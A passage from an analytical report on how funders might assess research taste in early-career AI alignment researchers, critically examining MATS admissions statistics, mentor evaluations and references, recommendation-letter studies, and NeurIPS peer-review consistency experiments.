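At Yale, range restriction was probably a smaller problem than the tiny samples. In the two spring cohorts the group admitted about 15 of 22 interviewees, and the correction formula would raise an observed correlation of 0.20 only to about 0.28. But the 95% confidence interval for the autumn 2019 cohort ran from −0.37 to 0.69, so the scores could have been anything from misleading to highly predictive. The organisers accepted this, but replied that interviews took a lot of time and that two years of data had shown no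 sign of a benefit. That is a reasonable argument for dropping the interviews, though the data do not show that the scores were worthless.

Following up the rejected applicants would not have shown whether the signal tracks taste or visibility, because the fellowship itself draws people into the group. One commenter suggested choosing fellows at random from across the range of scores. A funder could try this on a small scale by funding a few applicants just below the usual cut-off and comparing them with those just above it.

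Selection can also make two unrelated strengths look negatively correlated. Imagine a fellowship whose applicants' taste and visibility are unrelated, and which adds the two together and admits the top tenth on the total. An applicant with average taste needs to be about 1.8 standard deviations above average in visibility to get in, while one who is 1.5 above average in taste needs only 0.3. Among the fellows, taste and visibility then have a correlation of about −0.7. Even if the fellowship admitted half of its applicants, the correlation would be nearly −0.5.

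An observer who met only the fellows might wrongly conclude that networking harms people's judgment. The same mistake is possible with any pair of signals. If a fellowship accepts people for strong publications or strong references, fellows with few publications will tend to have excellent references. Among fellows, publications may then seem not to predict performance, or even to predict worse performance.

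### The MATS admissions analysis

The most detailed numbers on selecting new alignment researchers come from a 10 May 2026 analysis of MATS admissions. It consists of 31 smaller analyses and focuses on the summer 2026 cohort (MATS 10.0), which drew about 2,200 applicants.

Those applicants went through three stages:

1. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose broad research tracks. An AI model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard.
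2. AI models graded the remaining applications against written criteria. On the empirical track, which covers experimental work, MATS combined the grades into a composite score, and about 600 people advanced.
3. Applicants chose streams, each a mentor or group of mentors that reviews its own applicants and ranks those it wants. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list.

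MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the composite score as 50% research skills, 35% technical execution and 15% soft skills. Technical execution is itself 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS multiplied the research skills score before adding the parts, by 1 if the applicant's experience directly matched the streams they applied to, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant.

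The composite runs from 0 to 4, and the multiplier can change it a lot. An applicant with 4 for research skills, 3 for every technical component and 2 for soft skills gets a composite of 3.35 with directly relevant experience and 2.55 with distant experience. MATS has good reason to want relevant experience for a project of about three months. But a physicist with excellent judgment about problems would receive the full penalty, and the formula has no separate term for problem choice that might offset it.

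MATS compared its signals with several outcomes. The main one for summer 2026 was whether at least one stream ranked the applicant, which is a measure of being chosen. A broader version counted anyone a stream had engaged with, such as by inviting them to an interview or work test. For earlier cohorts, MATS also had mentor evaluations, which average a mentor's ratings of a fellow's domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission. Other outcomes included later publications and reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans.

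#### How far to trust it

The analysis is unsigned. It mentions a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, and a "project memory", so an AI tool apparently did much of the work. It was meant to help MATS plan admissions for its autumn 2026 cohort.

MATS's own pages support the outline of the process, but none of them confirms the statistics. *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* credits someone called Sanyu with rerunning the AI grading on older applications, and MATS's staff page lists a Sanyu who runs the application process. *Summer 2026* gives the same cohort size, 120 fellows with 100 mentors. The application page for the winter 2027 cohort describes a similar sequence, with central evaluations before mentors rank applicants.

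The commentary is careless in places. MATS writes that the lowest three fifths of empirical-track applicants "essentially never" reached the streams, but its table shows that 16%, 30% and 31% of those three groups did, partly because some people advanced by special routes. The analysis also treats the summer programme as already under way on 10 May, although MATS had scheduled it to start in June. The tables are probably more reliable than the commentary. MATS made no overall correction for running so many comparisons, so an isolated striking result could easily be luck, and a pattern that recurs in several cohorts deserves more weight.

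#### The composite score and being chosen

MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* contains a clear example of a circular test. It measures prediction with the AUC, the chance that a randomly picked success scored higher than a randomly picked failure, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Among all 1,683 applicants on the empirical track, the composite had an AUC of 0.82 for predicting who would be ranked.

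But MATS had used the composite to decide which applicants the streams would see, so the streams couldn't rank the rest. Among the 791 applicants they did see, the AUC was 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.72). MATS rightly treats this as the fairer test, though range restriction may make the AUC somewhat too low. The streams and the AI graders were also judging many of the same facts about each person, so some agreement is unsurprising and doesn't show that either was right.

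MATS could not yet compare the composite with mentor evaluations, because the summer fellows had none. The nearest substitute was a take-home test designed by Anthropic, which 87 applicants completed. The rank correlation between the composite and the test score was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.26. In *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, MATS cautions that the correlation would probably be higher among all applicants, since the test-takers had already passed a demanding selection.

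#### Applications and later performance

For three earlier cohorts, MATS could ask the more useful question of how well applications predicted mentor evaluations. It fitted a regression for each cohort, which finds the weighting of application features that best matches the evaluations. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports how much of the variation in evaluations each weighting explained. MATS summarises the results as less than 25%, but two of the three figures in its table are higher.

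Even meaningless features, such as digits from the fellows' phone numbers, would explain some of the variation in the evaluations, because some weighting of them would fit slightly by chance. On average, the share they explain is roughly the number of features divided by one less than the number of people. MATS appears to have used five features in the first cohort and nine in each of the others. The last column gives adjusted R², the usual correction for this effect.

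| Cohort | Fellows | Features | Variation explained | Expected by chance | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 5 | 8% | 9% | 0% |
| 8.0 | 67 | 9 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 9 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

In cohort 7.0, the application features did no better than random numbers. Random numbers would match the 34% in cohort 8.0 only about 3 times in 1,000, but they would match the 26% in cohort 9.0 about one time in ten. So there is good evidence that the features had some predictive value in cohort 8.0, but only weak evidence in cohort 9.0.

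The difference may come from the features available. In the two later cohorts, central reviewers had scored each applicant's research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. When MATS tested these four scores alone, on slightly different samples, they explained 16% of the variation among 86 fellows in cohort 8.0 and 18% among 59 in cohort 9.0, compared with about 5% and 7% expected by chance. Counts of skills that an AI model extracted from applicants' CVs explained only 5% and 6%, which is close to chance. The human reviewers seem to have noticed something that the counts did not capture. This comparison did not include the full composite, which uses much more than counts.

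These shares are probably lower than they would be among all applicants, because MATS selects only about 4–7% of them. The standard correction for this range restriction doesn't fit, because mentors chose fellows for many reasons besides these features. Noise in the mentors' ratings would also lower the shares. If half the variation in ratings were noise, even perfect knowledge of the fellows could explain only the other half.

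The outcome measures appear rough. Mentors' four ratings mostly rise and fall together, which MATS attributes to a halo effect, where one overall impression colours every rating. Mentors and the reviewers of research plans also agreed little about who was doing well. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports rank correlations between their scores of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the three cohorts. The two groups may have valued different things, or one or both may have measured performance badly.

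Fellows often don't choose their own problem, which is the larger difficulty for a funder interested in problem choice. According to MATS's summer 2026 listing, mentors in one stream would assign the project direction, while fellows in another would by default pick from several projects, though applicants could also pitch their own. In a public exchange about the programme, a MATS representative agreed that a growing number of mentors care mainly about skill in carrying out research.

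## Mentor endorsements and references

A mentor's endorsement may be the best evidence a funder can get about someone with a short record if the mentor has watched the applicant make research decisions for months, knows the field well enough to tell good decisions from bad ones, and would lose credibility by recommending someone who later disappoints. In that case, a grantmaker can learn more from one phone call with the mentor than from several hours with the application.

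### Why employers rely on references

MATS Research interviewed hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that they relied on endorsements more than on any other signal. They learned much more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague's strong praise, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. MATS Research attributes this to a shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can supervise only a few junior people well, so organisations look for candidates who need little supervision and try hard to avoid hiring mistakes.

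Praise had to come from someone whose standards the employer knew. Interviewees gave little weight to generic academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant." They wanted fellows to leave programmes like MATS with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed of execution, communication and independence.

The interviews are good evidence of what employers use, but they don't show that it works. One person conducted all 23 and wrote up his impressions without counting how many interviewees held each view. MATS also chose the organisations, and it has an interest in the result because its mentors write many of these references.

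Employers and funders may also need different things from a reference. MATS Research found that technical organisations currently prefer people who can quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. A mentor who has supervised such a person can vouch for them with confidence. But a funder paying for six months of independent work needs to know what the person will do without an agenda to follow.

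### How much a mentor sees

In their review of the summer 2023 MATS cohort, Rocket, Gil and colleagues asked fellows how much control they had over their research direction. About a quarter had total control, another quarter received a project or picked one from a list, and the rest were somewhere in between. In the following cohort, MATS found that mentors most commonly "shaped" the fellow's research. MATS also says on its current programme page that fellows and mentors develop research directions together.

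A mentor's influence on the choice of project is probably good for the research. One fellow in the 2023 cohort thought they would have worked on far less promising things without their mentor's research taste. But when a mentor praises a project they helped choose, a funder learns mostly about the mentor's taste.

Mentors also spend less time with fellows than "months of observation" suggests. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow reported communicating with their mentor for two hours a week, or about 20 hours over the ten-week programme. Mentors scored fellows halfway through, so a typical score was based on about ten hours of contact, plus whatever the mentor had read. That is still several times longer than a grantmaker can spend on an application.

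Fellows have reasons to hide some of the most informative evidence from their mentors. Rocket and colleagues note that fellows can be reluctant to reveal problems because mentors evaluate them for places in later stages of the programme, and possibly for outside grantmakers. A fellow who wastes three weeks on a bad idea and conceals it will seem to have better judgment than one who admits the mistake after four days. Because of this reluctance, MATS initially kept its coaching staff separate from evaluation. The next cohort's coaches passed some information to mentors, and one mentor said that without it they would have noticed their fellow's difficulties much later or not at all.

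Career pressure also limits what mentors can observe. In a public discussion of MATS, one mentor said that fellows' careers benefit most from projects whose results outsiders can easily recognise, even when the mentor would rather they spent the time thinking. This mentor had started choosing fellows who seemed happy to think for the whole programme without producing much. A reference from such a mentor could contain a lot of evidence about how a fellow chooses problems, but an employer might find it thin.

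### Whether mentors can judge taste, and say so

MATS lets mentors choose their own fellows because it considers mentors the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. That is plausible, but judging who can contribute to a project is different from judging who could choose a good project alone. A critic in the same public discussion thought that most of the mentors doing good research did not necessarily know what mattered most for the field. A MATS representative said that many technical mentors seem to expect people to learn taste on the job. Such a mentor could write an enthusiastic reference without having thought about the fellow's choice of problem.

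Even mentors who do think about a researcher's taste may disagree, as the safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study did about proposals. A mentor's endorsement of that taste is therefore stronger evidence for a funder who has reason to trust the mentor's own.

Most mentors also have few fellows to compare. The summer 2023 cohort had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, an average of four fellows per mentor. The summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, an average of 1.2. A mentor who has supervised two people can't say much about whether one of them is in the top tenth. Some mentors return for several cohorts or supervise students elsewhere, and their comparisons are more informative.

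Mentors risk much less damage to their reputations by exaggerating a fellow's research taste than by exaggerating the fellow's technical skill. A bad recommendation hurts a mentor only if somebody notices that it was bad and remembers who made it. An employer will discover within weeks that a new hire can't write working code. Poor problem choice may take years to become apparent, and even then people may disagree about whether the choices were poor.

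A generous endorsement has little downside for the mentor and helps someone they probably like. It may also help the mentor. MATS lists research assistance among the benefits of mentoring, and a grant may let the fellow continue a project that the mentor wants finished. In both of these cohorts, mentor endorsements helped determine who received a place in the programme's extension, where most fellows continued the same work.

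### What a high score means

In summer 2023, MATS asked mentors to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they supported each fellow continuing their research. A 1 meant the mentor would be fine with the research stopping, a 5 meant they were on the fence, and a 10 meant they would be very disappointed if it stopped. The average was 8.1, and 94% of fellows received at least a 7. MATS later added that 28% had received a 9 and 18% a 10, which leaves 48% with a 7 or 8.

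Readers disagreed about what these numbers meant. One suggested that people generally treat 7 and 8 as neutral, and another that raters tend to inflate scores however the scale is labeled. But a MATS mentor wrote that they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, and had felt bad about giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified. So an 8 might be strong praise from one mentor and indifference from another, and a funder can't tell which from the number alone. Rocket and colleagues acknowledged that each mentor had their own standards. They also expected that some of the fellows would never do research valuable enough to justify mentoring them, which is hard to reconcile with scores this high.

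For the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS changed the wording to ask mentors whether the fellow should receive further support from MATS or grantmakers. A 5, the middle of the scale, now meant that the mentor moderately preferred the fellow to continue, but the average was again 8.1.

Something similar may have happened to the scores for taste. In 2023, mentors gave fellows an average of 7.1 for how well they could adjust their research direction independently, where a 7 meant that the fellow could typically find and pursue fruitful directions alone. In the next cohort's self-assessment form, that description was attached to an 8, but mentors' average rating was 7.2. If mentors saw the same form, their ratings would mean that the typical fellow was less independent than in the previous cohort. It seems more likely that mentors regard 7 as a decent score and pay limited attention to the labels.

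Questions about specific achievements separated people much better. MATS asked the winter mentors what each fellow could probably achieve within a year if the fellow wanted to. The mentors thought that, of the 56 fellows they assessed, 43 could publish a first-author paper at a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 9 could found a new AI safety research organisation. These are guesses, and none directly concerns problem choice. But a funder learns more from hearing that a fellow is one of those 9 than from a score of 8.

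Scores from different years are also hard to compare. MATS found that the average mentor evaluation stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 for the four cohorts before summer 2026, although the programme had become far more selective since its early years. MATS concludes that changes to its selection process have not visibly improved the quality of fellows. But fellows may have improved while mentors raised their expectations, since mentors probably compare fellows with other recent ones. If so, the scores could still help rank people within a cohort, but people who received a 7.5 in 2024 and in 2026 might differ considerably in ability.

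### One opinion or four

In these later cohorts, mentors rated domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission. MATS had asked about research taste separately in 2023, but these four ratings don't include it or problem choice. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* looked for the single weighted combination of the four ratings that captured the most variation between fellows. If the ratings were unrelated, the best combination would capture little more than 25%. It actually captured 62%, 60%, 66% and 69% in cohorts of 76 to 106 fellows, which implies an average correlation of 0.5 or a little higher between pairs of ratings.

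MATS attributes the correlation between the four ratings to a halo effect. This is plausible, because it is hard to see why else ratings of technical skill would track ratings of commitment to the mission so closely. But fellows who are good at one thing may also tend to be good at others. Some mentors may also rate more generously than others. If one mentor mostly gives 9s and another mostly gives 6s, the four ratings will be correlated across the cohort even if both mentors judge each quality separately.

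Some fellows had more than one evaluation, and MATS averaged them. Comparing them instead would help show whether halo effects or generosity explain the pattern. If they do, a mentor's rating of a fellow's skill should predict that mentor's rating of the fellow's commitment much better than it predicts another mentor's.

MATS goes a little too far in treating the evaluations as a single score. A second combination of the ratings captured another 21% to 23% of the variation in every cohort. The full set of percentages is consistent with the ratings forming two pairs, with correlations of roughly 0.65 to 0.8 within each pair and 0.35 to 0.5 between them. The pairs are probably the two technical ratings and the two about AI safety. A funder may therefore be able to use a mentor's scores to partly distinguish how capable the fellow seems from how engaged they are with AI safety. A fellow could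 do well on both while working on a question that somebody else chose.

The scores also depend on the match between the fellow and the mentor. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* suggests that factors such as mentor fit and the project account for much of a fellow's performance. A mediocre score may mean only that the fellow needed weekly advice and had a mentor who was rarely available.

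### Research plans as a check

The MATS data that bear most directly on problem choice are the grades reviewers give to the research plan each fellow writes during the programme. In winter 2023–24, the reviewers were MATS alumni, who gave up to 20 points for the threat model (the account of how AI could cause harm), 40 for the theory of change and 40 for the planned activities. So 60 of the 100 points depended on why the work mattered. MATS has since changed the criteria, and those for cohort 9.0 were the most ambitious.

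If mentors' scores reflected problem choice, fellows with high scores should usually have written plans that other people found convincing. But the rank correlations between mentors' scores and ratings of the plans were only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in successive cohorts. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* highlights the decline, but each cohort had only 72 to 98 fellows, so a drop of this size could easily be chance. Pooling the cohorts gives a correlation of about 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.25.

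One explanation is that the graders and mentors cared about different things. MATS suggests that the newer criteria may reward work that reduces AI risk, while mentors reward good execution. The summary of MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses* raises the possibility that the plan grades measure the programme's impact instead of the researcher's quality. If so, a funder could learn little from a mentor's endorsement about whether the fellow can identify an important problem.

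Noise could also hide a stronger relationship. The correlation between two noisy scores equals the correlation between the underlying qualities, multiplied by the square root of the product of the scores' reliabilities. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people. Suppose the reliability is 0.5 for mentors' scores and 0.3 for plan grades, which is a reasonable guess given how little the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed about proposals. A true correlation of 0.33 would then appear as 0.13. A correlation of 0.33 is still modest, but a funder could make some use of it.

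Fellows' incentives may have weakened the correlation further. In summer 2023, some fellows neglected the plan because they already had funding or didn't intend to apply for the extension, and some mentors told fellows to prioritize their research. A strong fellow who already had funding might therefore have submitted one of the worst plans. If this continued in later cohorts, it would lower the correlation for reasons unrelated to taste.

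The plans are also imperfect evidence of a fellow's own choices. A fellow whose mentor assigned the project has to justify the mentor's choice of problem. MATS staff ran workshops on the plans, and one mentor reported that a staff member had helped their fellow write up various reports. The grade may therefore partly measure skill in explaining a choice rather than in making one.

Later publications don't show which score is better. The plan grades had almost no correlation (−0.04 to 0.08) with whether fellows published or how many papers they produced. But cohort 9.0 had finished only a few months before the analysis, which left little time to publish, and a fellow can publish a sound paper on an unimportant question. Either way, a funder shouldn't assume that other people would find a fellow's research plan convincing because the mentor rates the fellow highly.

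### Referees on the application form

Applicants to the summer 2026 programme could name up to two referees. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* uses an AI model to sort these referees into types by where they worked, then compares how often streams ranked applicants with each type. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* makes a similar comparison of mentor evaluations for fellows in the previous cohort. The table leaves out referees the model could not classify.

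| Type of referee | Ranked, with this type | Ranked, without it | Difference in mentor score, previous cohort | Fellows with this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 19.6% | 7.2% | +0.33 | 32 |
| Academic, AI or machine learning | 11.3% | 7.1% | −0.49 | 40 |
| Academic, other science or engineering | 9.7% | 8.3% | +0.52 | 9 |
| Academic, social science, humanities or policy | 10.3% | 8.4% | 0.00 | 10 |
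| AI or machine learning industry | 10.2% | 8.3% | −0.33 | 21 |
| Government or policy | 12.2% | 8.3% | −0.15 | 5 |
| Other industry | 4.4% | 9.2% | −0.31 | 5 |

Among applicants with at least one classified referee, 19.6% of those with a referee at an AI safety organisation were ranked, against 8.9% of the others, which is a large difference. Across all applicants, those with a referee at an AI safety organisation were ranked nearly three times as often as the rest, but the rest then include 412 people with no classified referee. Many of these 412 had left the process before they reached the reference form, and only 3 were ranked.

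The association is weaker still among the 791 empirical-track applicants whom the streams could see. Having a referee at an AI safety organisation predicted who would be ranked with an AUC of 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.61). Ranked applicants were about 14 percentage points more likely than unranked ones to have such a referee. The number and types of referees together had an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.68 for the composite score. Reviewers could read the references before ranking anyone, so some of this prediction is circular.

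The comparison with mentor scores avoids that problem but relies on only 86 fellows. Those with a referee at an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65, and the rest averaged 7.31. MATS gives no margin of error. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.2 to 0.9, so the true difference could be zero.

The lower scores of fellows with academic machine learning referees may largely be the same result in another form, since someone who names two machine learning professors has no space for a referee from an AI safety organisation. The figure is therefore weak evidence that a professor's recommendation is a bad sign, especially since all the fellows had already passed a demanding selection.

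For 59 of these fellows, MATS also had the central reviewers' scores, which explained about 18% of the variation in mentor evaluations. Adding the information about AI safety referees did not raise that figure. The reviewers seem to have already picked up whatever the referee's employer revealed about a fellow's later performance, perhaps from the applicant's work history or stated motivation.

### Access or ability

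A referee at an AI safety organisation could be a sign of ability. These organisations are selective, so an applicant who has worked at one has usually persuaded someone knowledgeable to take them on. The applicant may also have learned there which problems matter and which approaches have failed.

But having an AI safety professional as a referee could also be a sign of access. In winter 2023–24, the median MATS fellow finished the programme knowing five more AI safety professionals they could ask for advice, any of whom might later serve as a referee. An equally able physicist in a city with no AI safety group would have to name a thesis supervisor. MATS describes having such a referee as the easiest possible indicator that someone is already in the field, which is probably the best description.

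Fellows with AI safety referees may have received higher mentor scores because half of a mentor evaluation concerns AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission. Someone who has already worked in the field should do well on both. If these fellows scored 0.66 higher on those two ratings and no higher on the technical ones, their average would be 0.33 higher, the difference MATS found.

MATS's own results are a reason not to follow its recommendation to show reviewers more prominently whether an applicant has a referee at an AI safety organisation. Reviewers already seem to use the relevant information, so showing this more prominently would probably do more to help applicants with connections than to identify stronger applicants.

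MATS tested only where the referees worked, not what they wrote. An applicant whose referee sent two lukewarm sentences counted the same as one whose referee called them the best junior researcher in years. A funder with several years of references on file could run a better test by removing the referees' names and employers, scoring what each referee wrote about the applicant's own decisions, and comparing the scores with independent judgments of the applicant's later work.

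### Research on recommendation letters

Universities have long relied on recommendation letters, and researchers have tested how well the letters predict students' performance. Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones (2014), in *A Meta‐analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions*, combined the available studies and found that letters had generally positive but weak correlations with several measures of performance. Letters added some information about who would finish a degree, which depends heavily on motivation. NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014) points out that most of the estimates are imprecise because they rested on only five or six studies.

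The same commentary suggests that letters may be even less useful in practice. The studies needed numerical scores for the letters, while most readers form a general impression and combine it with their other impressions. Applicants also choose writers who like them, and people who could write only a weak letter often decline. The writer's personality may affect a letter more than the applicant's ability does.

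*Rethinking Graduate Admissions*, a review of the evidence on selecting graduate students, reports that letter writers often disagree about the same applicant. In one experiment it describes, readers favoured candidates with inflated letters even when they knew about the inflation. A grantmaker who plans to discount exaggerated praise may therefore discount it too little. In studies of applicants for academic jobs, letters about women contained more hedging and faint praise than letters about men, and some of these phrases were associated with less favourable hiring decisions.

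The most detailed data come from economics. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) examines 6,320 applications to a leading PhD programme, with about 20,000 letters. Referees also rated each applicant's academic performance, research potential, intellectual potential and writing. More than half of the ratings put the applicant in the top 5% of the referee's comparison group, and referees often rated the same applicant very differently.

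Even so, the references contained useful information. Bai and colleagues combined the ratings and features of the letters, such as length and wording, into one score. They checked which of 2,456 earlier applicants had become assistant professors at a top-ten economics department five or six years later. An applicant whose reference score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.9 times the odds of getting such a job. The figure fell to 1.4 after they adjusted for the rank of the applicant's PhD programme, but it remained statistically significant, while the effect of standardised test scores did not.

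This is the best evidence here that references can predict something about a research career. But only 52 of the applicants got one of these jobs, and a job offer is itself another selection decision. The hiring committees didn't see the old references, though they may have admired the same well-connected people as the referees. Bai and colleagues also cite Grove and Wu's earlier study, *The Search for Economics Talent*, which found that students with more prominent referees published more in the long run. Prominent economists may be better at spotting talent, or their students may get better opportunities.

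Referees who wrote several letters were more useful than those who wrote only one. Their ratings followed applicants' test scores more closely and distinguished more sharply between applicants. They were also better known. Of the referees who wrote at least five letters, 54% were in the top tenth of a widely used ranking of economists, compared with 12% of those who wrote one. So a reader who gives more weight to famous referees may be getting better information but also rewarding applicants for having access to those referees.

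A funder can get some of the benefit without relying on fame by keeping a record of each referee's past ratings. Bai and colleagues compared each rating with the same referee's average and found that applicants rated above that average were more likely to be admitted, even after controlling for the ratings themselves. With such a record, a funder could give more weight to an 8 from a mentor who usually gives 6s than to a 9 from one who gives everybody 9s. This works only for referees who recommend many people, and a mentor with one fellow per year would take a long time to build a useful record.

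### Asking referees about decisions

MATS Research's interviewees wanted structured testimonials, which would make references easier to compare. But mentors who already rate a candidate's skill and commitment similarly may do the same for taste and communication, so a separate rating for research taste could just reflect their overall impression of the candidate.

Asking a mentor about particular events should work better than asking for a general opinion of the applicant. A funder could ask who proposed the research question, what else the applicant considered, which idea the applicant abandoned and why, and when the two disagreed and who turned out to be right. The answers give the funder facts to assess independently, and a vague answer is harder to mistake for praise. The funder can also ask how many people the mentor has supervised and how many of them chose problems better than the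 applicant did.

If several grantmakers hear the answers, they should score them separately before discussing them, as with proposals. Nobody seems to have tested whether this approach predicts problem choice, but it adds only a few minutes to a conversation many funders already have. If the referee can't recall any research decision the applicant made alone, the funder should treat the reference only as evidence about execution.

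## Prior machine learning publications

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at annual conferences, where several reviewers score each submitted paper and a committee accepts perhaps a quarter of them. For someone with a short record, one accepted paper may be the most solid item on the CV. The *MATS Winter 2023–24 Retrospective* reports that more than 60% of MATS fellows still named their publication record as an obstacle to an alignment career at the end of the programme.

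### What a paper shows about its author

An accepted paper shows that its authors ran the experiments, dealt with results that didn't fit, wrote everything up and persuaded several independent reviewers that the work met a technical standard. Many projects never get that far, so a first author has probably shown both persistence and skill. The evidence is weaker for the fifth of nine authors, because a reader can't tell how much of the work that person did.

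Papers contain much less evidence about problem choice. Ayoubi, Barbosu and colleagues (2020) point out in *What matters in funding* that published topics may reflect filtering by mentors, co-authors and reviewers. Publications also cover only the successful part of a scientist's work, so a student who dropped four bad ideas in a month can end up with the same CV as one who never had an idea.

Acceptance doesn't show that the question matters for safety either. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* accepts papers whose claims are well supported and would interest some of its readers, "even if the contribution or significance of the work is modest", according to its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*. Reviewers for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, do consider significance. But under the 2014 instructions that Cortes and Lawrence (2021)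 reproduce in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, they considered whether other people were likely to use or build on the ideas. A slightly better way to fine-tune chatbots could do well by that standard without making future systems any safer.

### Publications that predict publications

In *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, MATS tested whether features of applications predict which fellows go on to publish. The features include a coding test score, level of education and counts of skills. For the two latest cohorts, they also include the central reviewers' scores, one of which rates the applicant's publication record.

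| Cohort | Fellows | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Rough AUC from meaningless features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 42 | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 7.0 | 26 | 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.97 | 0.80 or more |
| 9.0 | 87 | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.74 |

MATS calculated these AUCs in-sample, meaning it tested each model on the same fellows it had used to fit the model, and warns that they are probably optimistic. The last column roughly estimates the AUC that features unrelated to publishing would reach on average in such a test. It assumes five features in the first two cohorts and nine in the others, as MATS's notes suggest. The reported AUCs are no better than these estimates. Their confidence intervals exclude 0.5, but even unrelated features would average above 0.5 when a model is tested on its own training data. So application features may predict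 publication, but these results don't show it.

The models for cohorts 6.0 to 8.0 also seem to leave out many of the most successful fellows. MATS assigned each person to their latest cohort, and fellows who continued into the extension apparently have a separate label, such as 8.1. Only 21 people remained in cohort 8.0, and 48% of them had published, compared with 63% of the 75 people in 8.1.

In cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, the reviewers' score for publication record contributed more to the prediction than any other feature. MATS calls this unsurprising, since the score draws on the applicant's earlier publications. People who have published before know how to do it, and may already have papers under way or collaborators who will include them on future papers.

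Even a reliable result of this kind would provide little evidence about problem choice. Someone who picks safe, fashionable questions or belongs to a productive laboratory can publish both before and after the fellowship, and would then count as evidence that prior publications predict success. A better test would use an outcome that doesn't reward publishing itself, such as independent ratings of the questions fellows chose once they were free to choose. Mentor evaluations at least don't count papers, but the reviewers' scores predicted them only weakly.

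Differences in how long people have had to publish also distort these comparisons. If each cohort includes the people who continued into its extension, 76% of fellows in the sixth cohort had published by the time of the analysis, 77% in the seventh, 59% in the eighth and 14% in the ninth. This drop doesn't show that the later fellows were worse, because the sixth cohort had had about two years to publish and the ninth about six months, and a conference can take three months to review a paper. For the same reason, a funder can learn almost nothing from an applicant's lack of publications if the applicant entered the field eight months ago.

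### How much luck decides acceptance

In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the conference's 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and they disagreed on 43, including 21 that only the first committee accepted. The second committee therefore accepted about 51% of the papers the first had accepted and about 18% of those the first had rejected. If the decisions had been random, both figures would have been around 25%.

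NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was much larger. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and that about half of the list of accepted papers would again have been different with different reviewers. Reviewing was about as inconsistent as in the first experiment, despite the field's growth.

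Most of the 2014 disagreement seems to come from differences of opinion. After adjusting for some reviewers scoring more generously than others, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the remaining variation in scores reflected opinions particular to one reviewer. Reviewers had to combine rigour, clarity, originality and significance into a single number, and may have weighted them differently.

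This noise in reviewing can affect whether a junior researcher has a publication to list. If a paper has an independent 50% chance of acceptance at each of three conferences, submitting it once gives the author a 50% chance of a publication, and resubmitting after each rejection raises that to 88%. An author who resubmits may only have had more time, or a supervisor who knew that a rejection means little. Of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence later found 427 in other venues, many of them highly regarded. They conclude that people should be very wary of judging researchers by their number of papers at top conferences, especially early in a career, when there are few papers to average over.

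Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether the 2014 reviewers had recognised the papers that later became influential. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had almost no correlation with citations seven years later (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at spotting strong ones.

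Range restriction probably explains part of this, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores. The near-zero correlation therefore doesn't show that acceptance was uninformative, but it does suggest that a funder shouldn't give much weight to how enthusiastic an accepted paper's reviews were. The reviewers' confidence in their judgments predicted citations better (0.25), and so did a separate yes-or-no question about potential impact (0.16). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which readers may also cite more. None of these correlations is strong, and citations are a flawed measure.

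### Famous names and institutions

A famous author or employer can help a paper through review when reviewers know who wrote it. The organisers of WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining, gave each submission to four reviewers. Two could see the authors' names and employers (single-blind), and two could not (double-blind). In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) estimate that seeing this information multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies.

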